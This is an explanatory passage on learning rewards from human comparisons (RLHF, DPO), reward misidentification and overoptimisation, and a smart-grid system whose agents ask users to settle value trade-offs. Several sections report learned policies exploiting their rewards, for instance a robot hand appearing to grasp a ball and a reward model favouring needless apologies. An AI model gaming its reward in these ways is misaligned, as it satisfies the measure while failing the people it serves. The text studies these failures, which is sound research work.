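A weighted sum can also be too simple to fit the answers. Partial heating, option B, scores 0.55 and 0.5. The scores of A and C average 0.55 and 0.55, so under any positive weights at least one of them beats B. If the occupant preferred B to both, this reward model could reproduce her answers only by giving both values negative weights, which would be absurd. Most reward models are neural networks, which don't have this limitation. The loss is the same, but the gradient step changes thousands or billions of parameters, the network's adjustable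 numbers, instead of two weights.

### Backflips and Atari games

Researchers had tried versions of this loop on small problems for several years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. They could pick a clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds.

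Christiano and colleagues added to the basic method by averaging the predictions of several reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which these models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way helped on some tasks and hurt on others. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat a standard agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agents trained on human answers failed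 to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

They also taught simulated robots behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A different robot learned to run on one leg after 800. The researchers made these comparisons themselves. Each result with human feedback on the standard tasks comes from a single run, so the experiments are better evidence that the method can work than of how reliably it works.

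People found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. In a test with simulated feedback, reward models fitted to comparisons also did much better on the robotics tasks than ones fitted to exact scores, but neither had a consistent advantage in the Atari games.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents then learned to play Pong without losing or scoring a point, repeating the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from comparisons of an untrained agent's play, and it captured only part of what makes good Pong.

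### From robots to language models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used so far, the model is a policy, the prompt is the state, and the response is the action. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each whole response a single number.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts, with a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They did not maximise the learned reward alone. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

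R(x, y) = r(x, y) − c · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the learned reward, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers call it β, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The penalty discourages the policy from always giving the same response and keeps its responses similar to those used to train the reward model.

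People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the largest such model's summaries over the human ones by roughly 5 points, to about 65%.

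Two years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general requests. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example responses to some prompts and ranked the model's responses to others. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. They used about 13,000 prompts for the examples, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

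The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a large improvement on GPT-3, the model it started from. Contractors preferred its responses 85% of the time when the two models were the same size, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. When the answer was supposed to rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of human values.

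### Direct preference optimisation

Training with a reward model is complicated because a developer has to train several networks and keep generating new responses during reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Their derivation starts from the penalised reward above. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises it on average has a known form:

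π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / c) / Z(x)

This is the softmax choice rule with 1/c in place of β, except that each response also counts in proportion to its probability under the original model. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

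r(x, y) = c · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Writing y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(c · log[π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − c · log[π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)])

The loss now depends only on the probabilities that the two language models give to the responses, so a program can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in the household example, the step is larger when the current ranking is wrong.

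Suppose the original model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, and training has changed these to 0.04 and 0.005. One probability has doubled and the other has halved, so the logarithms of the two ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. The implied probability that the person prefers the first response is 0.80 with c = 1 but only 0.53 with c = 0.1, so with the smaller c the policy would have to move much further from the original model to fit the same answer.

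Direct preference optimisation still learns a reward, but the reward is implicit in the policy. It also assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so any problem with that assumption affects it too.

Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 chose their model's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with a reward model and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. When people compared the two models' summaries, they preferred those from direct preference optimisation 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures against human-written summaries were 36% and 26%. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the evidence that the method works on unfamiliar material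 was preliminary.

### What developers use now

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the largest developers still rely on human comparisons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training texts. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 partly on information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated, and it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer. Neither description shows how much of the data consists of human comparisons, since preferences can also come from another model and human trainers do more than compare responses.

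Pairwise comparisons remain standard training data for reward models, but researchers increasingly combine them with other information, such as written critiques, which can show why someone preferred a response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains exclusively on pairwise preferences, some of which come with critiques. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) uses 60,000 pairwise preferences, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The other 48,000 record only which response won, and some come from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022.

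Other researchers turn preferences into rubrics, lists of written criteria for a good response. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model proposes five rubrics for each human comparison, and a second check keeps those that reproduce the person's preference. During training, a judge model uses the rubrics to compare two new outputs. The preferred one gets a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one. The rubrics still depend on people's comparisons, but they are much easier to read and criticise than the parameters of a neural network.

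Some methods train the reward model without human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several leading language models score each response against a rubric and uses the median score on each criterion as the training label. This reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the models share. *Rubricon* (2026) used automatically generated rubrics as the reward for training a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a health benchmark, then tested the model on 500 further prompts with rubrics that experts had written. Human judgement entered this experiment mainly through the experts' criteria, not through choices between responses.

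### Features that go along with preference

The reward model has to infer which features of a trajectory made the person prefer it. Suppose that, across all the evenings the occupant compares, the living room is warmer when power use is higher. A reward model could then predict her preference for warmer evenings from power use alone. An agent trained on that model might earn a high reward by running the oven with the windows open, which uses power without keeping the living room warm.

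In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, from which a program generated 52,326 comparisons without errors. The reward model's inputs also contained everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

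| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher returns than the good ones in all three tasks, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, most example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with success, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

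*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and relates it to a failure in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and agents can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. Those agents have access to the true reward throughout training, whereas a reward learned from comparisons can itself be wrong.

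Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant features, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved the reaching policy. Adding noise to the comparisons made policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. One model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. When the reward model for feeding had no information about the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, succeeded 99% of the time.

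These results came from small networks and artificial preferences, but language models have similar problems. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A good answer to a complaint may well contain an apology, but a model that optimises this reward will also apologise when there is no reason to.

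### The fall in true quality

Even a fairly good reward model can become a poor measure of quality if an agent optimises it hard enough. To study this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised responses against a small reward model and measured the quality with the gold model.

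They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In both cases, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. They fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

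Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and measures how far optimisation has moved the policy. The constant a describes the early gain and b the strength of the later losses. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a gold score of 1.36 when d is 2.7. At d = 7.4 the gain has fallen to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than the original. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

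Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Using a larger language model as the policy made over-optimisation neither better nor worse, though only two sizes were compared.

Part of the gap between the two scores is noise. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error of equal variance, about half of any apparent gain comes from the error. With such noise, true quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore think the fall in true quality comes mostly from responses unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

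The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so this experiment leaves out the error that arises when people prefer what merely looks good. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Stiennon and colleagues also found over-optimisation with human judges. When they optimised their summariser far enough against the reward model, the model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

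Direct preference optimisation is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of models trained this way by how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to human-written ones. This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved away from the original model, following the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

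### Why a low error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons left out of its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, examines what a good fit to the comparisons guarantees once a policy optimises the reward. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low expected error on the training data does not guarantee a good policy.

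The oven example illustrates why. Suppose the oven ran with the windows open on one in every thousand evenings in the training data. The reward model wrongly ranks these evenings highest but ranks all the others correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such an evening, so the model predicts at least 99.8% of the occupant's answers correctly. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will run the oven with the windows open every night. If such evenings were rarer, the model's accuracy would be higher and the agent would behave just as badly.

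A learned reward's accuracy is averaged over the training data, but optimisation favours the highest reward wherever it occurs. A sufficiently low average error rules out serious mistakes if there are only a few possible trajectories and each is reasonably common in the data, because a serious mistake about any of them would noticeably raise the average. This standard is realistic for three ways to heat a house, but not for a language model, because almost every possible response is extremely rare. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar problems remain when the policy is penalised for moving away from a reference policy.

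### Remedies

A developer can limit how hard the policy optimises the reward, or try to make the reward more accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that both are necessary. Limiting optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable, and a better reward can still fail if the policy optimises it aggressively.

The KL penalty is the most common way to limit drift, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty that discouraged their robots from leaving the range of the training data, and performance became even worse because the robots learned to exploit the penalty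 too. The survey describes other ways to limit drift, such as restarting training episodes from states in the original preference data, or capping and reshaping the reward.

Another approach is to correct a known bias. Length is the obvious candidate because trained models often write too much. But the length correction tested in the 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *IR³* (2026) proposes a more general correction, which splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploitation. Training can then use only the clean part, penalise the other part, or keep the other part below a fixed limit. This depends on identifying the bad features correctly. In the feeding task, the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model also needed to recognise feeding.

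Using several reward models may be safer than using one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early demonstration. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later versions, some of which share most of a network to save computation or average several models' parameters into one. It also warns that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases however carefully developers train it. Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes. If all the training data show the spoon coming from the front, every member can learn the same wrong rule.

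*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses information from the policy to update the reward model during training. As evidence that this information is useful, it compares the policy's internal activity on over-optimised and normal responses, in several groups with eight of each kind, and finds clear differences. This is encouraging for detecting over-optimisation, but a difference in averages doesn't show how often a detector based on it would miss a new kind of exploitation.

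Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes has a more direct justification, because people then judge the kinds of behaviour that the agent has recently discovered. This prevented the endless rallies in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit for language models. If a policy covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b · d · log k higher than with a single stage. In the invented example above, two stages would raise the score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues had not tested. New comparisons also take more human time, and they don't correct errors that people make consistently.

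A high score from the reward model is poor evidence that a policy is good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats over-optimisation as a central concern and recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements, prompts designed to make it fail, and separate safety tests. The simplest such test for the household agent would be to let the occupant live with the policy for a few evenings and then ask her opinion.

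## How the smart-grid agents ask people to settle dilemmas

Inverse reinforcement learning and pairwise comparisons both produce a single reward function, and an agent that maximises it settles every later trade-off without consulting anyone. Chaput and colleagues wanted people to see the difficult trade-offs and settle them themselves. In their system, QSOM-MORL, an agent asks its user only when no action is good enough on every moral value. The user also decides when the agent should reuse the answer.

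The last four letters of the name stand for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a separate reward for each objective. Researchers often combine these rewards into one number. Chaput and colleagues object that this leaves ethical choices to engineers and makes behaviour harder to explain. They also hope that people will learn from the questions. A user may discover a conflict between comfort and carbon emissions that she hadn't noticed, and may reconsider her priorities once she sees their effects.

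*Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes the same system at greater length and also covers the designs that failed.

### A simulated neighbourhood

The agents manage buildings in a simulated smart grid. An earlier chapter of the thesis, *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, treats the smart grid as a realistic test case for methods that don't depend on it. Scheirlinck, Chaput and Hassas (2023), in *Ethical Smart Grid*, released a simulator of this kind for other researchers.

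Each agent uses energy to keep the people in one household, office or school comfortable. It observes 11 numbers, some about its own building, such as the charge in the battery, and others about the neighbourhood, such as the energy available on the local grid. Each action is six numbers that set how the agent uses its battery, the local grid and the national grid.

The four moral values are well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. Each has its own judging agent, a program that designers wrote to score behaviour on that value alone, with a maximum reward of 1. A judging agent uses an argumentation graph, a network of arguments in which some defeat others. In an invented example, "this house drew a lot of power during a shortage" might count against a house on equity, unless "its battery was empty" defeats that argument.

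Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that no one may be able to write down a value such as human dignity in full. Their judges reward or punish identifiable aspects of a value and may miss unusual cases. The designers therefore decide what counts as equitable or sustainable behaviour, while users decide how much of each value is enough and which action to take when the agent asks. A user who disagrees with the equity judge's definition of equity can't change it by answering questions.

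### Learning the options

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it needs some options and a good estimate of how each one performs. It gets these in a training phase that involves no user.

The observations and actions can take infinitely many values, so the agent uses self-organising maps to reduce them to a manageable number. A self-organising map is a set of prototypes that gradually move to cover the data, with each new input assigned to the nearest prototype. One map turns the 11 observations into one of a fixed number of states, 144 in one of the thesis experiments. Another holds nine prototype actions. A table stores the Q-values for each state and action. The researchers preferred a table to a deep neural network because the agent has to read and compare the Q-values.

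To improve a prototype action, the agent adds random noise to its six numbers and tries the result. If the noisy version does better than the prototype's Q-value predicted, the agent moves the prototype towards it. With four separate rewards, though, the noisy version may do better on one value and worse on another. The agent therefore uses a list of weights w to decide whether to move the prototype. It does so if

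w · r + γ · max (w · Q(s′, a′)) > w · Q(s, a)

where each dot between w and a list stands for a weighted sum. A set of weights together with its own maps and tables is an exploration profile. There are five profiles, each trained by a separate agent. One gives every value a weight of 0.25. Each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the other three.

The small weights let a profile that specialises in one value still respond to changes in the others. Suppose a prototype has Q-values of [0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3] and a noisy version earns [0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4], ignoring later rewards. The profile that specialises in the first value scores these at 0.75 and 0.76, so it adopts the improvement. With weights of 1 and 0, both would score 0.8. However, a loss of 0.1 on the first value would lower the score by 0.09, and the other three would each have to rise by 0.9 to make up for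 it.

Chaput stresses that these weights only guide exploration and never choose an action for the user. After training, the agent pools the profiles, which gives it 5 × 9 = 45 actions to consider in any situation. The weights still affect the numbers that the user sees, however. The program updates the Q-value for each moral value k separately:

Q_k(s, a) ← α · [r_k + γ · Q_k(s′, a∗)] + (1 − α) · Q_k(s, a)

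Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and a∗ is the next action that scores highest under the profile's own weights. The well-being profile's Q-values therefore predict what will happen if the agent keeps putting well-being first. A user's answers may lead the agent to act quite differently later, and the predictions may then be wrong. The error should be small if each decision has little effect on later ones, but neither the thesis nor the paper measures it.

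During training, agents also need to try all the actions about equally often, so that one lucky result doesn't mislead them. When they chose actions at random, the standard deviation of the number of tries across the actions in a state averaged 2.4. Chaput then had the agents always take the least-tried action, which reduced the average to 0.4, and later had them choose randomly between ties. Each action may still be tried only a few times. With 144 states and nine actions, a profile has 1,296 state-action pairs to learn about, so 10,000 training steps would allow fewer than eight tries per pair on average.

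In the thesis experiment, the five profile agents trained alongside 26 others, which managed 20 households, five offices and a school. The profile agents therefore learned their actions on a grid they shared with other buildings.

### Good enough on every value

Raw Q-values would mean little to a user, partly because they keep growing during training. In Chaput's example, a Q-value reaches 6 after 5,000 steps and 11 after 10,000. The program therefore keeps a second table, updated by the same rule but with every reward set to its maximum of 1. Dividing the first table by the second gives each action a score between 0 and 1 on each value. A Q-value of 6 scores 0.86 if the maximum is 7, but only 0.55 if the maximum is 11.

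The theoretical maximum assumes perfect rewards at every step, which may be impossible in the actual grid. A user who asks for 60% on sustainability may be asking for more than any action can achieve.

The user sets an ethical threshold for each value, and an action is acceptable if its scores reach all the thresholds. In the thesis, each user has one set of thresholds, such as 80% on the first value and 75% on the second. The paper also allows alternative sets, so a user could accept either at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. A situation is a dilemma if none of the available actions is acceptable, which is a looser definition than the one in moral philosophy.

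Chaput started from Bonnemains's definition of a dilemma as a situation with at least two possible decisions, all of them unsatisfactory. He first counted an action as unsatisfactory if another action beat it on at least one value. Under this rule, every situation was a dilemma unless its Pareto front contained a single action, which never happened in his early experiments.

A single action is unlikely to dominate all the others, partly because even tiny differences count. An action with Q-values of [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9] does not dominate one with [0.900001, 0, 0, 0], though almost everyone would choose the first. The specialised profiles also search for actions that excel on different values, which makes a dominant action less likely. Adding more values reduces the chance further, because each gives every action another opportunity to score highest on one of them.

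With thresholds, an action has to meet the user's standard instead of beating every other action. The same situation can therefore be a dilemma for one user and routine for another. Chaput regards this as an advantage because people can choose how often the agent consults them.

The agent still uses the Pareto front to discard options before it asks a question. However, it compares raw Q-values, which depend on how many updates they have had. Each profile divides situations into states in its own way, so two profiles may have had very different numbers of updates for the same evening. An action with a Q-value of 6 out of a possible 7 on every value would lose to one with 6.5 out of 11, even though the first action's scores are much higher. Comparing scores would avoid this problem.

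If at least one action is acceptable, the agent doesn't ask. It takes the acceptable action with the highest sum of Q-values.

### Deciding when to ask again

An agent that asked its user about every dilemma would save them no work. It can't reserve each answer for an identical situation, because 11 continuous observations almost never repeat exactly. A choice made at 2:00 a.m. should also apply at 2:01, but perhaps not at 7:00.

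Chaput first tried to group dilemmas by the states that the agent already used. Each of the five profiles assigned the situation to one of its states, and dilemmas with the same list of five states went into the same group. This guaranteed that all dilemmas in a group offered the same options. But a run of 10,000 steps produced 1,826 different lists, more than half of which appeared only once, and he thought 1,826 questions were far too many.

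He then tried AING, a clustering algorithm that starts a new group whenever a situation is too far from the existing ones. Successive dilemmas were so scattered that it kept creating new groups. A single measure of distance also doesn't reflect how people weigh differences, since someone may not care about a minute's difference but care a great deal whether comfort falls from 50% to 49%.

In the final version, the user defines a context by setting a lower and an upper bound for each of the 11 observations. A dilemma belongs to the context if every observation lies within its bounds. Because users set the bounds, they can take into account things that the agent can't observe, such as their own state of mind.

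When a dilemma falls outside every existing context, a window opens with sliders for setting the bounds of a new one. Other tabs show bar charts of the options' six parameters and their predicted effects on the four values. The user sets the bounds and picks an action, in either order, and the program stores them together. From then on, the agent takes that action in any dilemma within those bounds.

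The program shortens the list of options before showing it. If two actions on the Pareto front differ by less than 3% on all six parameters, it removes one, since users don't need to choose between drawing 600 and 590 watt-hours. It keeps actions that the judges score alike but that do different things, because a user might care whether her power comes from the battery or the national grid.

### The cold evening again

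The household agent's three options show how much depends on the thresholds. Full heating (A) scores 0.9 on well-being and 0.2 on sustainability, partial heating (B) scores 0.55 and 0.5, and waiting (C) scores 0.2 and 0.9.

| Thresholds for well-being and sustainability | Acceptable options | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | None | Asks the occupant |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | B | Heats partly |
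| 0 and 0 | A, B and C | Heats fully or waits |

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 and the occupant answers the question by choosing B. She sets the context to between six and ten in the evening with an outdoor temperature below 5 degrees, and leaves the other sliders at their full range. At eight the next evening, when it is 3 degrees outside, the agent chooses partial heating without asking her. At eleven it has to ask again because the time is outside the range she set.

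With thresholds of 0, all three options are acceptable, so the agent compares their sums. A and C each add up to 1.1 and B to 1.05, so the agent takes A or C. The same happens with any pair of thresholds up to 0.2. An occupant who lowers her thresholds from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore no longer gets the compromise, B, even though it still meets her thresholds.

This happens because adding up the scores gives every value equal weight. Chaput designed the system to avoid hiding trade-offs in a sum, but whenever several actions are acceptable, the agent still chooses between them by sum. Alternative thresholds don't solve this. If the occupant would accept either 0.5 on both values or 0.8 on well-being with 0.1 on sustainability, A and B are both acceptable, and the agent takes A.

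Chaput recognises part of this problem and recommends setting thresholds too high rather than too low, because a high threshold leads to unnecessary questions while a low one lets the agent take actions the user might not want. This is sensible advice for a patient user, but someone who gets tired of the questions will probably lower the thresholds and then have less say in what the agent does.

### Forty-two questions

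To test the system, Chaput acted as the user of one agent for 10,000 steps. The agent asked him 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. It made about 237 decisions on its own for every question it asked.

All 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas. Chaput thinks he may have set the thresholds too high, and describes the run as a sort of worst case for the number of questions. With lower thresholds, the agent would have settled some situations without him. Because the agent met no routine situations, the experiment didn't test whether it can tell them from dilemmas.

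Another experiment in the paper suggests why acceptable actions were so scarce. Chaput and colleagues generated 20 random lists of value weights and had an agent follow each list for 10,000 steps, using the actions learned in training. Every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one value. One reached about 0.8 on both well-being and affordability but only about 0.4 on equity. All of them scored around 0.2 on sustainability. If the learned actions can do no better than that, a sustainability threshold of even 0.4 would make nearly every situation a dilemma.

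The paper also reports a hypervolume of 0.103, which Chaput and colleagues call low. Hypervolume measures the share of all possible score combinations that at least one policy matches or beats on every value, so a perfect policy would give 1. The low figure mainly reflects the problem with sustainability, because with that score stuck near 0.2, the hypervolume could not have gone much above 0.2 however well the agents did on the other three values. Chaput and colleagues suggest that better exploration would help. The thesis chapter adds that a value may be harder to learn because of how its judge works, or that high scores may be impossible in some situations. The experiments do not separate these explanations, which matters to users because more training would help only if the problem is insufficient exploration.

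The number of questions also depends on how broadly the user defines each context. Chaput's first context covered only the first step, when most observations still had default values. His second covered about 400 dilemmas and his third about 800. If he had left every slider at its full range on the first question, the agent would never have asked another. A small number of questions therefore shows that the system can save work, but not that it makes the right decisions. Researchers could check the decisions by showing the user a sample of the 9,958 automatic ones and asking which the user would have made differently. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports doing this.

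The filtering worked well, leaving the user few enough options to compare. In the paper, the Pareto front reduced the 45 actions to 5 to 28 (16 on average), and removing near-duplicates left 2 to 7 (4 on average). The thesis chapter also reports 42 questions in 10,000 steps, but gives 8 to 25 actions before near-duplicates were removed and 2 to 6 afterwards. Neither the paper nor the chapter explains the difference.

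Chaput also described three scripted users for a second test, meant to show that agents learn to follow their users' preferences. The "flexible ecologist" picks the most sustainable action that keeps well-being above a certain level, or maximises well-being if no action does. The "activist ecologist" picks the most comfortable action that keeps sustainability above a certain level, or maximises sustainability if no action does. The third user puts affordability first during the day and well-being first at night.

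On the cold evening, the two ecologists would both choose B if their minimum level were 0.45. With a minimum of 0.6, the flexible one would choose A and the activist would choose C. A good test would check whether the agents reproduce such differences, including in situations where they don't ask the user. The thesis chapter's results section gives no results for the three users, and the paper doesn't mention them. The evidence that the system learns to follow a person's preferences therefore comes from one run with one user, who had designed the system.

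### From the simulator to a real house

Each context has 11 lower and 11 upper bounds, so defining 42 contexts means setting as many as 924 bounds. A user can leave many sliders at their full range, but still has to consider whether each observation matters. An ordinary occupant would probably find it much harder to say which levels of energy on the local grid should count as the same situation than to choose between three ways of heating the house. Chaput calls the prototype interface "most certainly confusing for lay users". In the paper, he and his colleagues suggest that a clustering algorithm could propose contexts for the user to accept, reject, merge or split.

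The prototype also requires an immediate answer, even at three in the morning. Chaput suggests that the agent could take a default action, such as the one with the highest average score, and save the question for later. The agent would then not have to wake the user, but many of the first night's decisions would follow a rule that the user never chose.

A user's answers may also go out of date, because the program stores the chosen action and repeats it without checking that it is still a good choice. This was safe in Chaput's first version of contexts, where all dilemmas in a group offered the same options with the same Q-values. Contexts drawn by users can include many different states, so the options and Q-values may differ.

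Suppose the occupant has stored B, partial heating, for cold evenings and has not limited the share of wind power. On a windy evening, full heating might score 0.9 on well-being and 0.55 on sustainability, while partial heating scores 0.55 and 0.53. Full heating is better on both values, but with thresholds of 0.6 the evening still counts as a dilemma, so the agent heats partly, which leaves her with a colder house and a worse result for the climate. The agent already computes the Pareto front at every step, so it could easily check whether the stored action is still on it and ask her again if it isn't.

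The actions also stay fixed after training, so the agent can't adjust if the house gets solar panels or the designers change a judge. Chaput proposes either alternating between training and use, or letting agents learn during use and showing people how uncertain each prediction is. Retraining could make stored answers wrong, because the program records each chosen action as a profile and a number, and the same number might refer to a different action afterward. Chaput suggests storing a rule instead, such as "choose the action that maximises well-being", which would still make sense if the actions changed. But a rule is harder for a user to state than a choice, and an agent that infers the rule from the user's choices may infer the wrong one.

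Users may also change their minds. The program could easily replace a stored action or move a bound, but the interface doesn't let users do this yet.

Users may never see some good options, because training with one general profile and four specialised ones may miss compromises between them, such as actions that serve two values well and neglect the others. More profiles could fill these gaps. Adding more moral values would create other problems, because fewer actions would meet every threshold and more would end up on the Pareto front. Chaput thinks four values may already be a lot.

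Thresholds are difficult to set without knowing what the agents can achieve. Telling users that sustainability scores hover around 0.2 would keep them from demanding scores the agents can't reach, but Chaput worries that it might also lead them to settle for whatever the agents can do. He is right to worry, since a user who lowers her sustainability threshold to 0.2 will stop hearing about the problem. It would be better to find out whether the training, the judge or the grid is causing the low scores.

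### Preferences that change

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, reviews the Lyon team's own system, QSOM-MORL, alongside others. It lists four properties that an ethical agent should have: putting the user first, adapting to changing values, following norms such as laws, and taking other agents into account. It credits QSOM-MORL with only the first. The simulated buildings share a grid, but each agent learns independently from its own rewards.

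The review also describes systems that mix methods in other ways. MORAL learns several reward functions from experts' demonstrations by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, then asks the user questions to find out how to weight them. GUTS learns about the user and the environment at the same time in simple repeated-choice problems, and its designers proved a limit on how many questions it asks. Deschamps and colleagues warn that people's observed preferences can differ from their true ones, and expect this to matter more as the algorithms improve.

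Much of the team's work now falls under Acceler-AI, a French research project running from 2023 to 2027. It aims to combine people's stated preferences, lifelong learning and rules that limit what an agent may learn. Chaput also leads *ECIÉA*, a SyCoSMA project for 2026 and 2027 on explaining the behaviour of ethically aligned agents to users and regulators.

Timon Deschamps's doctoral research, which Matignon supervises with Chaput and Guillermin, is about preferences that change and that no set of weights can express. For example, weights can't express the preference of an occupant who demands at least 0.5 on both values, because only B satisfies her and B never ranks first under positive weights. Researchers describe preferences like hers with a non-linear utility function, which scores each combination of results by a rule other than a weighted sum.

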